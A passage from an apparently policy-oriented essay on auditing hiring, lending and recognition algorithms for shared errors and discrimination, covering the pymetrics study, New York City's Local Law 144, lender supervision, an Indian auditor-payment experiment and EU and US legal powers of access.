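Companies' models may fail on the same cases simply because those cases are hard. Suppose three models each have an error rate of 20%, but a quarter of the cases are hard and each model gets 70% of those wrong. Each model's error rate on the easy cases is then 3.3%. Even if the models err independently within each group, all three will be wrong on about 0.25 × 0.7³, or 8.6%, of all cases. That is more than ten times the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

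Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the commercial services. It reproduced the observed pattern only if roughly a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average, which the researchers considered extreme. In one of the sets of faces, ten people had labelled each photograph, and the three services failed together more often on photographs that the labellers disagreed about. But even on photographs that everyone had labelled the same way, the services shared more mistakes than they would have if their errors were independent. In the skin images, the two models shared mistakes only about as often as independent errors would produce, wherever both dermatologists were right. Difficulty for humans therefore seems to explain some of the pattern, and possibly more of it in medicine than in reading faces.

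Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the measured correlation between models' mistakes depends on this allowance for difficulty. They analysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they allowed only for each model's overall accuracy, the models' mistakes were strongly correlated. When they also allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

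However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, because some of them could answer questions that OpenAI's models could not.

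An agency that audits three or ten companies therefore can't use their results alone to separate hard cases from weaknesses that all the systems share. It could have people attempt a sample of the cases that every company got wrong. If people can easily understand a recording, the software is at fault, and some company should be able to fix it. If they can't understand it either, a better microphone may help more than a better model. Either way, the speaker has no working product, so the agency should also publish the unadjusted rate.

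### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues (2026) measured systemic rejection among real job applicants. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, built all the employers' models, so the study shows what happens when many employers use the same supplier. It cannot show whether an applicant whom pymetrics rejects would do better with a rival vendor.

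The vendor passed the four-fifths rule across all applications, but not in every position. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants. Without the correction for the number of positions tested, the count would be 136 (17.6%). With the correction, the test flagged 5.3% of positions for Asian applicants and only 0.5% for white applicants, so it does not produce a high rate of flags for every group.

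Pooling hides these results because a model that favours one group offsets another model that disfavours it. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The vendor's overall selection rates for men and women could be identical. Even pooling similar jobs can mislead. For Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio was 0.81, just above the limit, but one position in six showed adverse impact.

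About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the affected positions, and 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded at this stage. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure is 29,320. An agency that tests a vendor with many models should therefore report each model's result and how many people that model affects.

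The researchers then counted the people whom pymetrics had not recommended for any position. They made up 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten, though the second figure is only about 20 of 522 people. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applications, the models' average, about 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions and one in 6,000 for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rates more carefully, from the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, and the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications.

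Some of the excess comes from employers using the same model. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, and anyone who applies to two companies that share a model gets the same score from both. But few people had done so. A more common cause may be that pymetrics stores each person's gameplay for 330 days and uses it for every application in that period, so one bad session affects all of them.

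Applicants also differ in ability, so competent recruiters with no connection to each other would tend to reject the same weak candidates. To check this, Bommasani and colleagues looked at the study that sent 83,000 invented applications to large US employers, and found that rejections there closely matched the independent rate. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is less convincing because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants would probably have produced some excess even without a common vendor.

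People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who apply ten times are likely to include unusually many people whom employers keep rejecting.

### Results for applications that nobody made

Bommasani and colleagues used the stored gameplay to learn what would happen if people applied more widely. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run each one's data through 495 of its models. The company's systems had changed over the years, so only 939 applicants had usable data. Their data produced about 465,000 results, almost all for applications that nobody had made. The method was possible because the models are deterministic and most of the games were the same for every position.

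No applicant was rejected by every model. The least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of the 495 models, or 11%. Such a person could still be rejected many times in a row, since 25 models picked at random would all reject them about 6% of the time.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they identified the models that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same positions, an average of 145 models per person, and drew applications at random from these. The systemic rejection rate fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. Because the applications are random, the result does not depend on who gave up and who kept applying. However, it still includes differences in ability, and a recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter.

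An agency could do the same with competing vendors if their models accepted the same data, or if volunteers completed every vendor's process. Either way, with a common audit set, the agency doesn't have to trace real applicants from one employer's records to another's.

### What the access agreement protected

Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that the researchers published in full. The company could review a paper for 30 days before publication and require the researchers to remove its confidential information. It could also ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent. It could not veto the paper or change the conclusions. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problems during the review and have the paper describe those efforts.

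These terms protected the researchers' conclusions but left the company in control of the evidence. Pymetrics extracted the records and ran the 495 models itself, and the agreement did not guarantee that the data were accurate. Either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. An agency that relied on this kind of agreement would face the same problem after its first critical report.

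### Who could be responsible

In the example of the three firms, each firm is responsible for rejecting two good candidates, but no firm alone decided that all three would reject them. Toups and colleagues point out that companies usually can't see each other's decisions, and that no company has an incentive to deal with systemic failures on its own. A company also gains as much from correcting a mistake on someone its rivals already serve as on someone every company fails.

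An agency with the full table could change this incentive. It could publish each company's error rate alongside the number of people whom only that company's model gets right. Suppose two companies each correct 20 mistakes. The first company's corrections are for people whom all its rivals fail, and the second's are for people whom all its rivals already serve. Both error rates improve equally, but only the first company helps 20 people who previously had no option. The agency should describe these people in general terms and keep the individual cases secret.

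When many employers use one vendor, the vendor is the obvious party to hold responsible because it can see results across all of them. But rival vendors may fail the same people because of something they share. In experiments for *Picking on the Same Person*, models that shared training data failed the same people more often, while results were mixed for models built on the same general-purpose model. If the vendors share training data, the agency might need to investigate its supplier.

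Some philosophers doubt that rejection by everyone is a distinct wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, if two employers each fill one job from the same three candidates and rank them at random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the employers share a ranking or use separate ones. They add that a shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find and correct.

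Hedden and Raghavan are responding in part to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argues that people whom a system excludes everywhere could reasonably reject that system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. Creel would prefer that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that more people get considered by a human at least once. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who still doesn't get a job.

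The argument about numbers is sound for a fixed supply of jobs, but many services in this field have no such limit. A speech recogniser can start to understand one more person without anyone else losing access, and a lender can often make one more good loan. In these markets, reducing shared mistakes helps some people without excluding others, so the case for making someone responsible for reducing them is stronger than in hiring.

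Reducing systemic failures may require little loss of accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. A market could therefore have fewer systemic failures even if no company's error rate fell.

An audit set contains only a sample of the people affected, and sometimes only invented people, so the agency can't contact everyone else whom every company's system fails. Toups and colleagues want regulators to create ways for such people to seek redress. For example, a loan applicant rejected by several lenders' models could be given the right to a human review.

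## How audit regimes have worked in practice, and who should do the testing

A fairness test is useful only if someone runs it, reports the result honestly and acts on it. Governments have tried several ways to arrange this. New York City makes employers hire an auditor, US financial regulators examine how lenders test themselves, and many American local governments ask vendors to describe their own products. None of these schemes tests competing models on a common audit set, but their failures are directly relevant to how an agency should organise such a test. The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

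### New York City's hiring law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

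The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The employer must publish a bad result but does not have to act on it, as Groves (2024) points out in *Code & conduct*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society. The law's designers hoped that publicity would be enough to make employers act.

Under the city's 2023 rules, auditors normally use historical data on how the tool treated real candidates. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records. An auditor may use test data only if there are too few historical records for a statistically meaningful result. Audits of rival products therefore usually cover different people, so nobody can rank the products by their published ratios. Pooling can also hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

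Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. DLA Piper lists three ways a tool can qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose one employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and each of two interviews 30%. The software is the heaviest criterion, so the employer needs an audit. A second employer gives the software 45% and a single interview 55%. It relies more on the software than the first employer does but needs no audit, as long as the score never overrules the interviewer.

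An interviewee told Groves that heavy lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the law. The duty to arrange an audit also moved from vendors to employers. If vendors had kept the duty, the city would have had at least one audit of every product on sale. Employers can end up arranging several audits of one product and none of its rival.

### Few published audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from about 5% of them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a count of 267 employers that found 14 audits, also about 5%. Groves could identify only about 20 employers in the whole city that had published one. By November 2024, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

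The employers without a published audit may still be complying with the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have decided that theirs does not "substantially assist" them. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that ignore the law.

Of the audits in *Null Compliance*, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers can see the result before they decide whether to publish it. Suppose 400 employers use such tools, and 100 of them have a tool that would fail the four-fifths rule. If 6% of the 300 employers with a passing tool publish their audits and 1% of the other 100 do, 18 of the 19 published audits will be passes. The published pass rate will be about 95%, although the true rate is 75%.

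Researchers quoted by Consumer Reports suggest that employers behave this way because lawyers may consider it safer to break the audit law than to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination suit. Employers would not have this choice if an agency ran the test itself and published every result.

The auditors Groves interviewed said their greatest obstacle was getting access to data. They also had no agreed standards for their role, and there is no consensus on what makes an auditor independent. But they credited the law with creating a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One interviewee, whose firm prepares companies for audits, called the law "the first pancake", meaning a bad first attempt that makes later ones better.

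### Enforcement in the first two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline advised one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

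Even a good helpline would probably have received few complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software ranked them low. If an employer illegally fails to disclose its tool, applicants may not know that it uses one.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. The department had not used its formal workbook for such checks or asked the city's technology office for help, although both were available. The 32 names came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

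The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check audits more thoroughly and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violators without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, so an employer that publishes nothing still runs little risk.

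### Lenders and their examiners

US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years and have used algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders test those algorithms. Every interviewee who worked for an institution under the lending laws described a compliance team, which is far from universal in unregulated industries.

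A typical lender sorts its models by how directly they affect customers. Staff then check each variable for a link to race or another protected characteristic, and some lenders sort the variables into green, yellow and red lists. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans, staff also compare outcomes between groups. If the gap is large, they look for a less discriminatory model that predicts almost as well. Most lenders remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of versions and pick the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the required performance.

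The interviewees did this work mainly because of examinations. Financial regulators can send examiners into a lender even if no one has complained, while the EEOC depends almost entirely on complaints from workers. One lawyer said the lender searched for fairer models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid a lawsuit. A supplier who also knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there and believed insurers would start only if someone required it.

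Many lenders also tested only for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Regulators gave little guidance on measures, so methods varied widely. One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the existing difference between groups. Another lender that used impact ratios could have failed the same model. A third often did no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them as standard practice. An examiner can judge each programme, but cannot use the results to compare the lenders.

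Executives make the final decision, and they can reject a fairer model as too expensive. Some modelling teams refused to accept any loss of accuracy. Two interviewees thought this was inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance slip by several per cent as it ages before they retrain it. Many lenders also keep race data away from the people who build models, to avoid any suggestion that race influenced the design. When a model failed a test at one lender, its builders had to change it without seeing the result.

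Black and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that examinations make companies do the work, but much weaker evidence that the work reduces discrimination, because the researchers did not measure borrowers' outcomes and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders. The lending laws also do not cover companies that only sell credit scores, so examiners can examine the companies that use those scores but not the sellers.

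A change of government can also weaken supervision quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the main regulators, announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue cases of bias on statistical evidence alone. This in effect ended its checks for unequal outcomes before it had changed its lending regulation. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders had no published results they could use to continue the work.

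### What vendors tell public buyers

Asking vendors for their own test results costs an agency almost nothing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a 23-question form for companies that sell AI to the public sector. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed forms and draws on interviews with 19 vendors and officials.

Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results. Most of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but no number. Vendors that gave a figure seldom described the data behind it. One reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and no vendor used a public data set. Twenty-two forms contained little or no relevant information about training data, though vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for.

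Many companies treated the form as an advertisement, understandably, because the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable register. One measured performance by how much time its product saved. Some feared that competitors would use public-records laws to get technical details. Others had built their products on another company's general-purpose model and did not know what data that company had used. The coalition mainly checked whether a form was complete, not whether the answers were true.

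The forms were voluntary and public, and many described products such as chatbots for residents or software that reviews building permits. A compulsory, confidential form for a lending model might contain much more. But these forms gave buyers no basis for comparing two vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the forms to start a conversation and rely on independent audits, trials or their own tests to judge quality.

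### Following the whole decision in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, had the opposite problem, because it had years of results but knew little about the software behind them. Its analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up a shortlist for the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the seven stages of this process using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

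Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which suggests equal treatment. The shortlists gave a different picture.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |

The process also matched women to jobs that paid €1,147 less on average, and a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, were missing from the data. The auditors could not find out whether the service had failed to reach them or someone had removed their records.

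The results also changed over time. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no known change to the software. The rates roughly halved over the same period, so the smaller gap may partly reflect tougher competition for places.

The evidence does not show whether TalentClue's system would have passed an audit of the kind New York requires, although Galdón-Clavell argues that it would have. New York's auditors calculate ratios for a tool's own output, and nobody could measure TalentClue's. The vendor did not disclose how the system matched and ranked candidates, and Barcelona Activa did not record its analysts' search terms, how often they used the platform's sex and age filters, or which profiles the platform left out. The disparities could therefore have come from the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates,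 whose qualifications were also missing from the data.

A common audit set could separate some of these causes. If the agency ran the same searches on the same stored profiles in TalentClue and its rivals, any difference between the results would come from the software. The agency would then need the records of real shortlists to see what the analysts added.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

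In New York the audited company hires and pays the auditor, as companies do in most industries. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified auditor every year. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify dishonest ones, and an auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

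The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the factories, without warning.
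4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious.

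Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The difference was partly due to a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from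 the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money mattered, but the researchers had not randomised when that pay began. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and factories pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

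### How far the result applies to algorithms

An auditor who measures impact ratios has the same conflict of interest as one who measures smoke, so random assignment and central payment should help in both cases. Rechecking should be easier for algorithms, because an agency that holds the test file and a copy of the model can rerun every audit. Visiting every factory would be expensive, but if the agency rechecks each report with a probability of only 20%, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that it misses all three reports an auditor has falsified.

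An agency that rechecks an auditor's work needs its own data, just as the engineers in Gujarat took their own samples from the chimney. If a company gives its auditor selected hiring records and gives the agency the same records, the recheck will confirm a misleading result. An independent audit set solves this problem, and the secret checking cases described earlier can help show whether the model tested is the one customers get.

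An auditor of algorithms also has more room than a pollution auditor to be lenient without lying. A pollution limit applies to a specified substance, but a fairness auditor may be able to choose the measure of fairness, the groups compared and the period covered. This is another reason for the agency to fix these choices in advance.

Random assignment would not have solved New York's main problem. The new system in Gujarat made reports more honest but did not clearly make factories more likely to submit them. Under the new system, 70% of factories submitted a report in each of the two years, compared with 74% and then 64% under the old system. Chance could explain both differences. New York would also need a list of the employers that have to submit an audit, and penalties for those that fail to submit one.

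Accurate reports alone would not have made the factories cleaner. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it had disconnected about one in ten of the factories in the year before the trial. New York's audit law does not penalize employers for a low impact ratio, so a more accurate audit gives them less reason to change than the factories had.

### Three proposals for who should test

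Supporters of testing by a public agency, such as NIST's tests of face recognition, don't want anyone who profits from the result to do the measuring. Kuehnert and colleagues likewise want researchers to help build the infrastructure public officials need to run their own evaluations. Some authorities, including the Netherlands Court of Audit and the Australian competition regulator, can already audit algorithms, but Groves notes that they have rarely done so.

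Others would leave the testing to outside auditors and regulate the auditors. Groves recommends standards for their work, a body to oversee them, guaranteed access to data, and a regulator that can inspect companies suspected of avoiding an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends that governments formally evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them. Financial auditing offers a model. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US non-profit board has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and set fines. Supporters expect a competitive profession to develop expertise that few agencies could hire.

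Gujarat's old system already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and the threat of losing their licence, yet their reports were still unreliable. Accreditation can keep out unskilled auditors, but it does not remove a skilled auditor's reason to please the client, so it needs to come with independent assignment, fixed fees and rechecks. Congress did not go that far either, and the Act left out compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported.

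Under the third proposal, companies test their own models and examiners check how they do it. Black and colleagues argue that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination have almost entirely overlooked this kind of supervision. A company's staff can test a model while they are still building it, when it is easier to change. They can also test hundreds of models for different customers, which would overwhelm most agencies. The lending interviews support the claim that supervision leads to regular testing, but they also show companies writing documents to defend models they had already decided to use.

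### Whether a fixed test misses the context

A common audit set requires a common procedure, and Galdón-Clavell objects to fixed procedures. Hiring in Barcelona involved job descriptions, search terms, software and human choices, and the unfairness could arise at any of them. On this view, regulators should require good outcomes and make each organisation justify its own methods and benchmarks, with continuous monitoring between formal audits. (Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out audits itself, and the paper envisages a role for independent firms in the monitoring.)

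The objection is right that a product test using stored profiles cannot show how an analyst in Barcelona will choose search terms. But the lending interviews show the risk of letting each organisation justify its own method. One lender builds thousands of alternative models, while another does no statistical tests, and each can present its approach as reasonable.

A fixed procedure can be detailed enough to catch much of what an overall average misses. The most striking gaps in Barcelona appeared when the auditors separated full-time from part-time jobs and grouped vacancies by salary. An agency could require every company to report those breakdowns, then investigate each deployer's process locally with methods that suit the case.

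Interviewees in lending also worried about rigid rules. Where regulators had given no guidance, some had tried better ways of reducing bias, which a list of approved methods might have ruled out. An agency can avoid this problem by specifying how it measures results and letting companies decide how to improve them.

### Cost, expertise and the risk of capture

No study has compared the three arrangements in the same market. The table sets out what the separate cases suggest.

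| | Agency runs the test | Accredited auditors | Companies test under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to set up, low for each extra company | Repeated for every audit, plus the cost of rechecks | Mostly the companies', plus examiners' salaries |
| Expertise | Agency must hire specialists | Auditors can specialise by industry | Company knows its own model best |
| Independence | Strong if the agency controls the data and budget | Weak if the client chooses and pays | Weak, except for the examiners |
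| Comparison between companies | Direct | Possible if all use the same people and measure | Poor unless the regulator sets a common test |
| Main route to capture | Lobbying over rules and budgets | Auditors' need for repeat business | Close, confidential relations with examiners |

Sharing an audit set can save a lot of money. Suppose it costs $500,000 to recruit people and establish the right answers, and $20,000 to run each company's model. An agency can test ten companies for $700,000, or $70,000 each. Ten auditors who each build their own set would spend $5.2 million, and their results would be harder to compare. The saving mostly disappears when a market has only one or two companies, or when a product can't be tested alongside any others.

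Public control does not guarantee competence or independence. New York's department missed most of the problems that another public body found in the same audits, and lobbying had weakened the law it enforces before any audit took place. Political leaders can also redirect an expert agency, as the case of the US consumer finance regulator shows. Publishing the procedure and every company's result, while keeping the people's data secret, would at least let outsiders notice when an agency stops testing or changes a measure to suit someone.

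The three arrangements have different strengths, so the work could be divided among them. The agency would compare products on the common set. Outside auditors would examine how employers or lenders use those products, and the agency would assign the auditors at random and pay them from a central fund. The companies would monitor their models between tests, and examiners would check that they do. Providers and deployers could finance all this through a levy based on their sales. No company would then negotiate a fee with its own examiner, and small vendors would pay less than large ones.

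A separate public auditor should also recheck a sample of the agency's work. In New York, such a check revealed that the department had found one problem where there may have been 17.

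## The law: access to models, data on protected groups, and what follows from a bad result

NIST can compare companies' face recognition algorithms without legal powers, because a good result helps a company sell its software. A hiring or lending company that expects a poor result has no reason to take part, so an agency that wants to test its model needs a legal right of access to it. The agency also needs permission to hold data on people's race or health, and a legal standard under which a bad result has consequences.

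### What European authorities can demand

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce most of the rules. They have long checked products like toys and machinery, and the AI Act gives them the same powers over AI systems. Under Regulation 2019/1020, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2024), they can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, and acquire a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. They can also order a company to correct a product, and ban the product if the company does not.

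The European Commission's *Article 74*, the Act's current text on market surveillance, gives authorities some further powers over high-risk systems. Providers must give an authority full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

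These additional powers cover records and code. An authority could use them to study a company's own fairness tests in detail, but it would have to rely on other provisions to submit its own cases, as running a common audit set requires.

The authority can acquire the product remotely and under a false identity, posing as an ordinary customer. The provider then can't give the authority special answers. This works well for a standard product, but less well for a vendor like pymetrics that trains a separate model for each client.

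Another option is for a body that enforces equality law to request a test. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether discrimination has occurred. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked. The article does not specify whose data to use, so a common audit set seems permissible. However, the procedure is designed for a suspected breach by one company, so comparing a whole market would need a justified request for each product.

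Until July 2026, equality bodies could request a company's documents directly under this article. They now have to go through the market surveillance authority, which asks the company if necessary. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government guide, adds that these bodies must already have their supervisory powers under national law.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the clearest power to examine a working model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and fine those that refuse. But the Office supervises only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines.

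This division could put competing companies under different supervisors. If one company builds a hiring assistant on its own language model and a rival builds one on a model licensed from another company, the AI Office supervises the first and a national authority supervises the second. The two authorities would have to agree on the audit set, the measure and the date of the test. The Act allows joint investigations only of kinds of high-risk system that present a serious risk in at least two member states.

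| Power | What the authority gets | Can it run its own audit set? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to documentation and data | The provider's records | No |
| Access to source code | Code, as a last resort | Only if it also gets the trained model |
| Acquiring a product, openly or under a false identity | The product that customers get | Yes, if a usable version is on sale |
| Test at an equality body's request | A technical test of one system | Probably |
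| AI Office's order for access | The working system | Yes, for systems it supervises |

Authorities may lack the staff to run such tests themselves. *Article 84* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", which can test systems at an authority's request. Such a laboratory could keep one audit set for all 27 EU countries. Funding is a harder problem, because authorities can recover the cost of testing only from companies found to have broken the rules.

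### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

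The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the change a rollback of safeguards that have not yet taken effect.

The Act's enforcement chapter already applies, but the article that defines high-risk systems has been postponed. Until December 2027, an authority therefore probably can't use the special powers over high-risk systems to examine a hiring model. It can still investigate practices that the Act bans outright.

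The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that launches a hiring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design won't have to comply, but a rival that launches a similar model in January 2028 will. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

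Other European regulators can act sooner. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets data protection authorities demand any information they need from a company that processes personal data, and enter its premises to inspect its equipment. These powers suit an investigation of one company's practices better than a comparison of products. Bank supervisors already make banks run their capital models on prescribed cases, for example in the European Banking Authority's annual exercise. From December 2027 they will normally also be the market surveillance authorities for banks' high-risk AI, including credit scoring. They would then have the legal powers and practical experience to run a common test.

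### Access in the United States

No general US law gives an agency the right to run its own cases through a private company's model. When a worker or one of the EEOC's own commissioners files a charge of discrimination, the EEOC can demand relevant evidence, including existing material such as stored applications, scores and validation studies. The law does not expressly allow the EEOC to make a vendor score a new set of people. It also forbids EEOC staff to publish this evidence before legal proceedings begin, which would rule out a public ranking based on it.

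The FTC has a broader power to gather information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file special reports without accusing them of wrongdoing. It could ask ten vendors for selection rates calculated in the same way, but each vendor's figures would describe a different group of applicants. It is less clear whether the FTC could make the vendors process new cases.

State laws on algorithmic decisions vary, and Colorado's falls far short of a right to test algorithms. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, according to Alston & Bird. Colorado replaced the law in May. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new version drops the duty of care to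 avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for deployers to run risk management programmes.

From January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to give deployers a description of their system's uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Developers do not have to report selection rates or error rates by group. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, which can include version numbers and logs of changes. A person who loses a job or loan through a decision that the system materially influenced can ask for the system's name, version and developer.

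Those details could make an outside audit more useful. If an agency finds a large gap in version 4.2 of a product, rejected applicants could find out whether version 4.2 assessed them. The agency would still have to obtain the product some other way.

### Trade secrets, terms of use and querying

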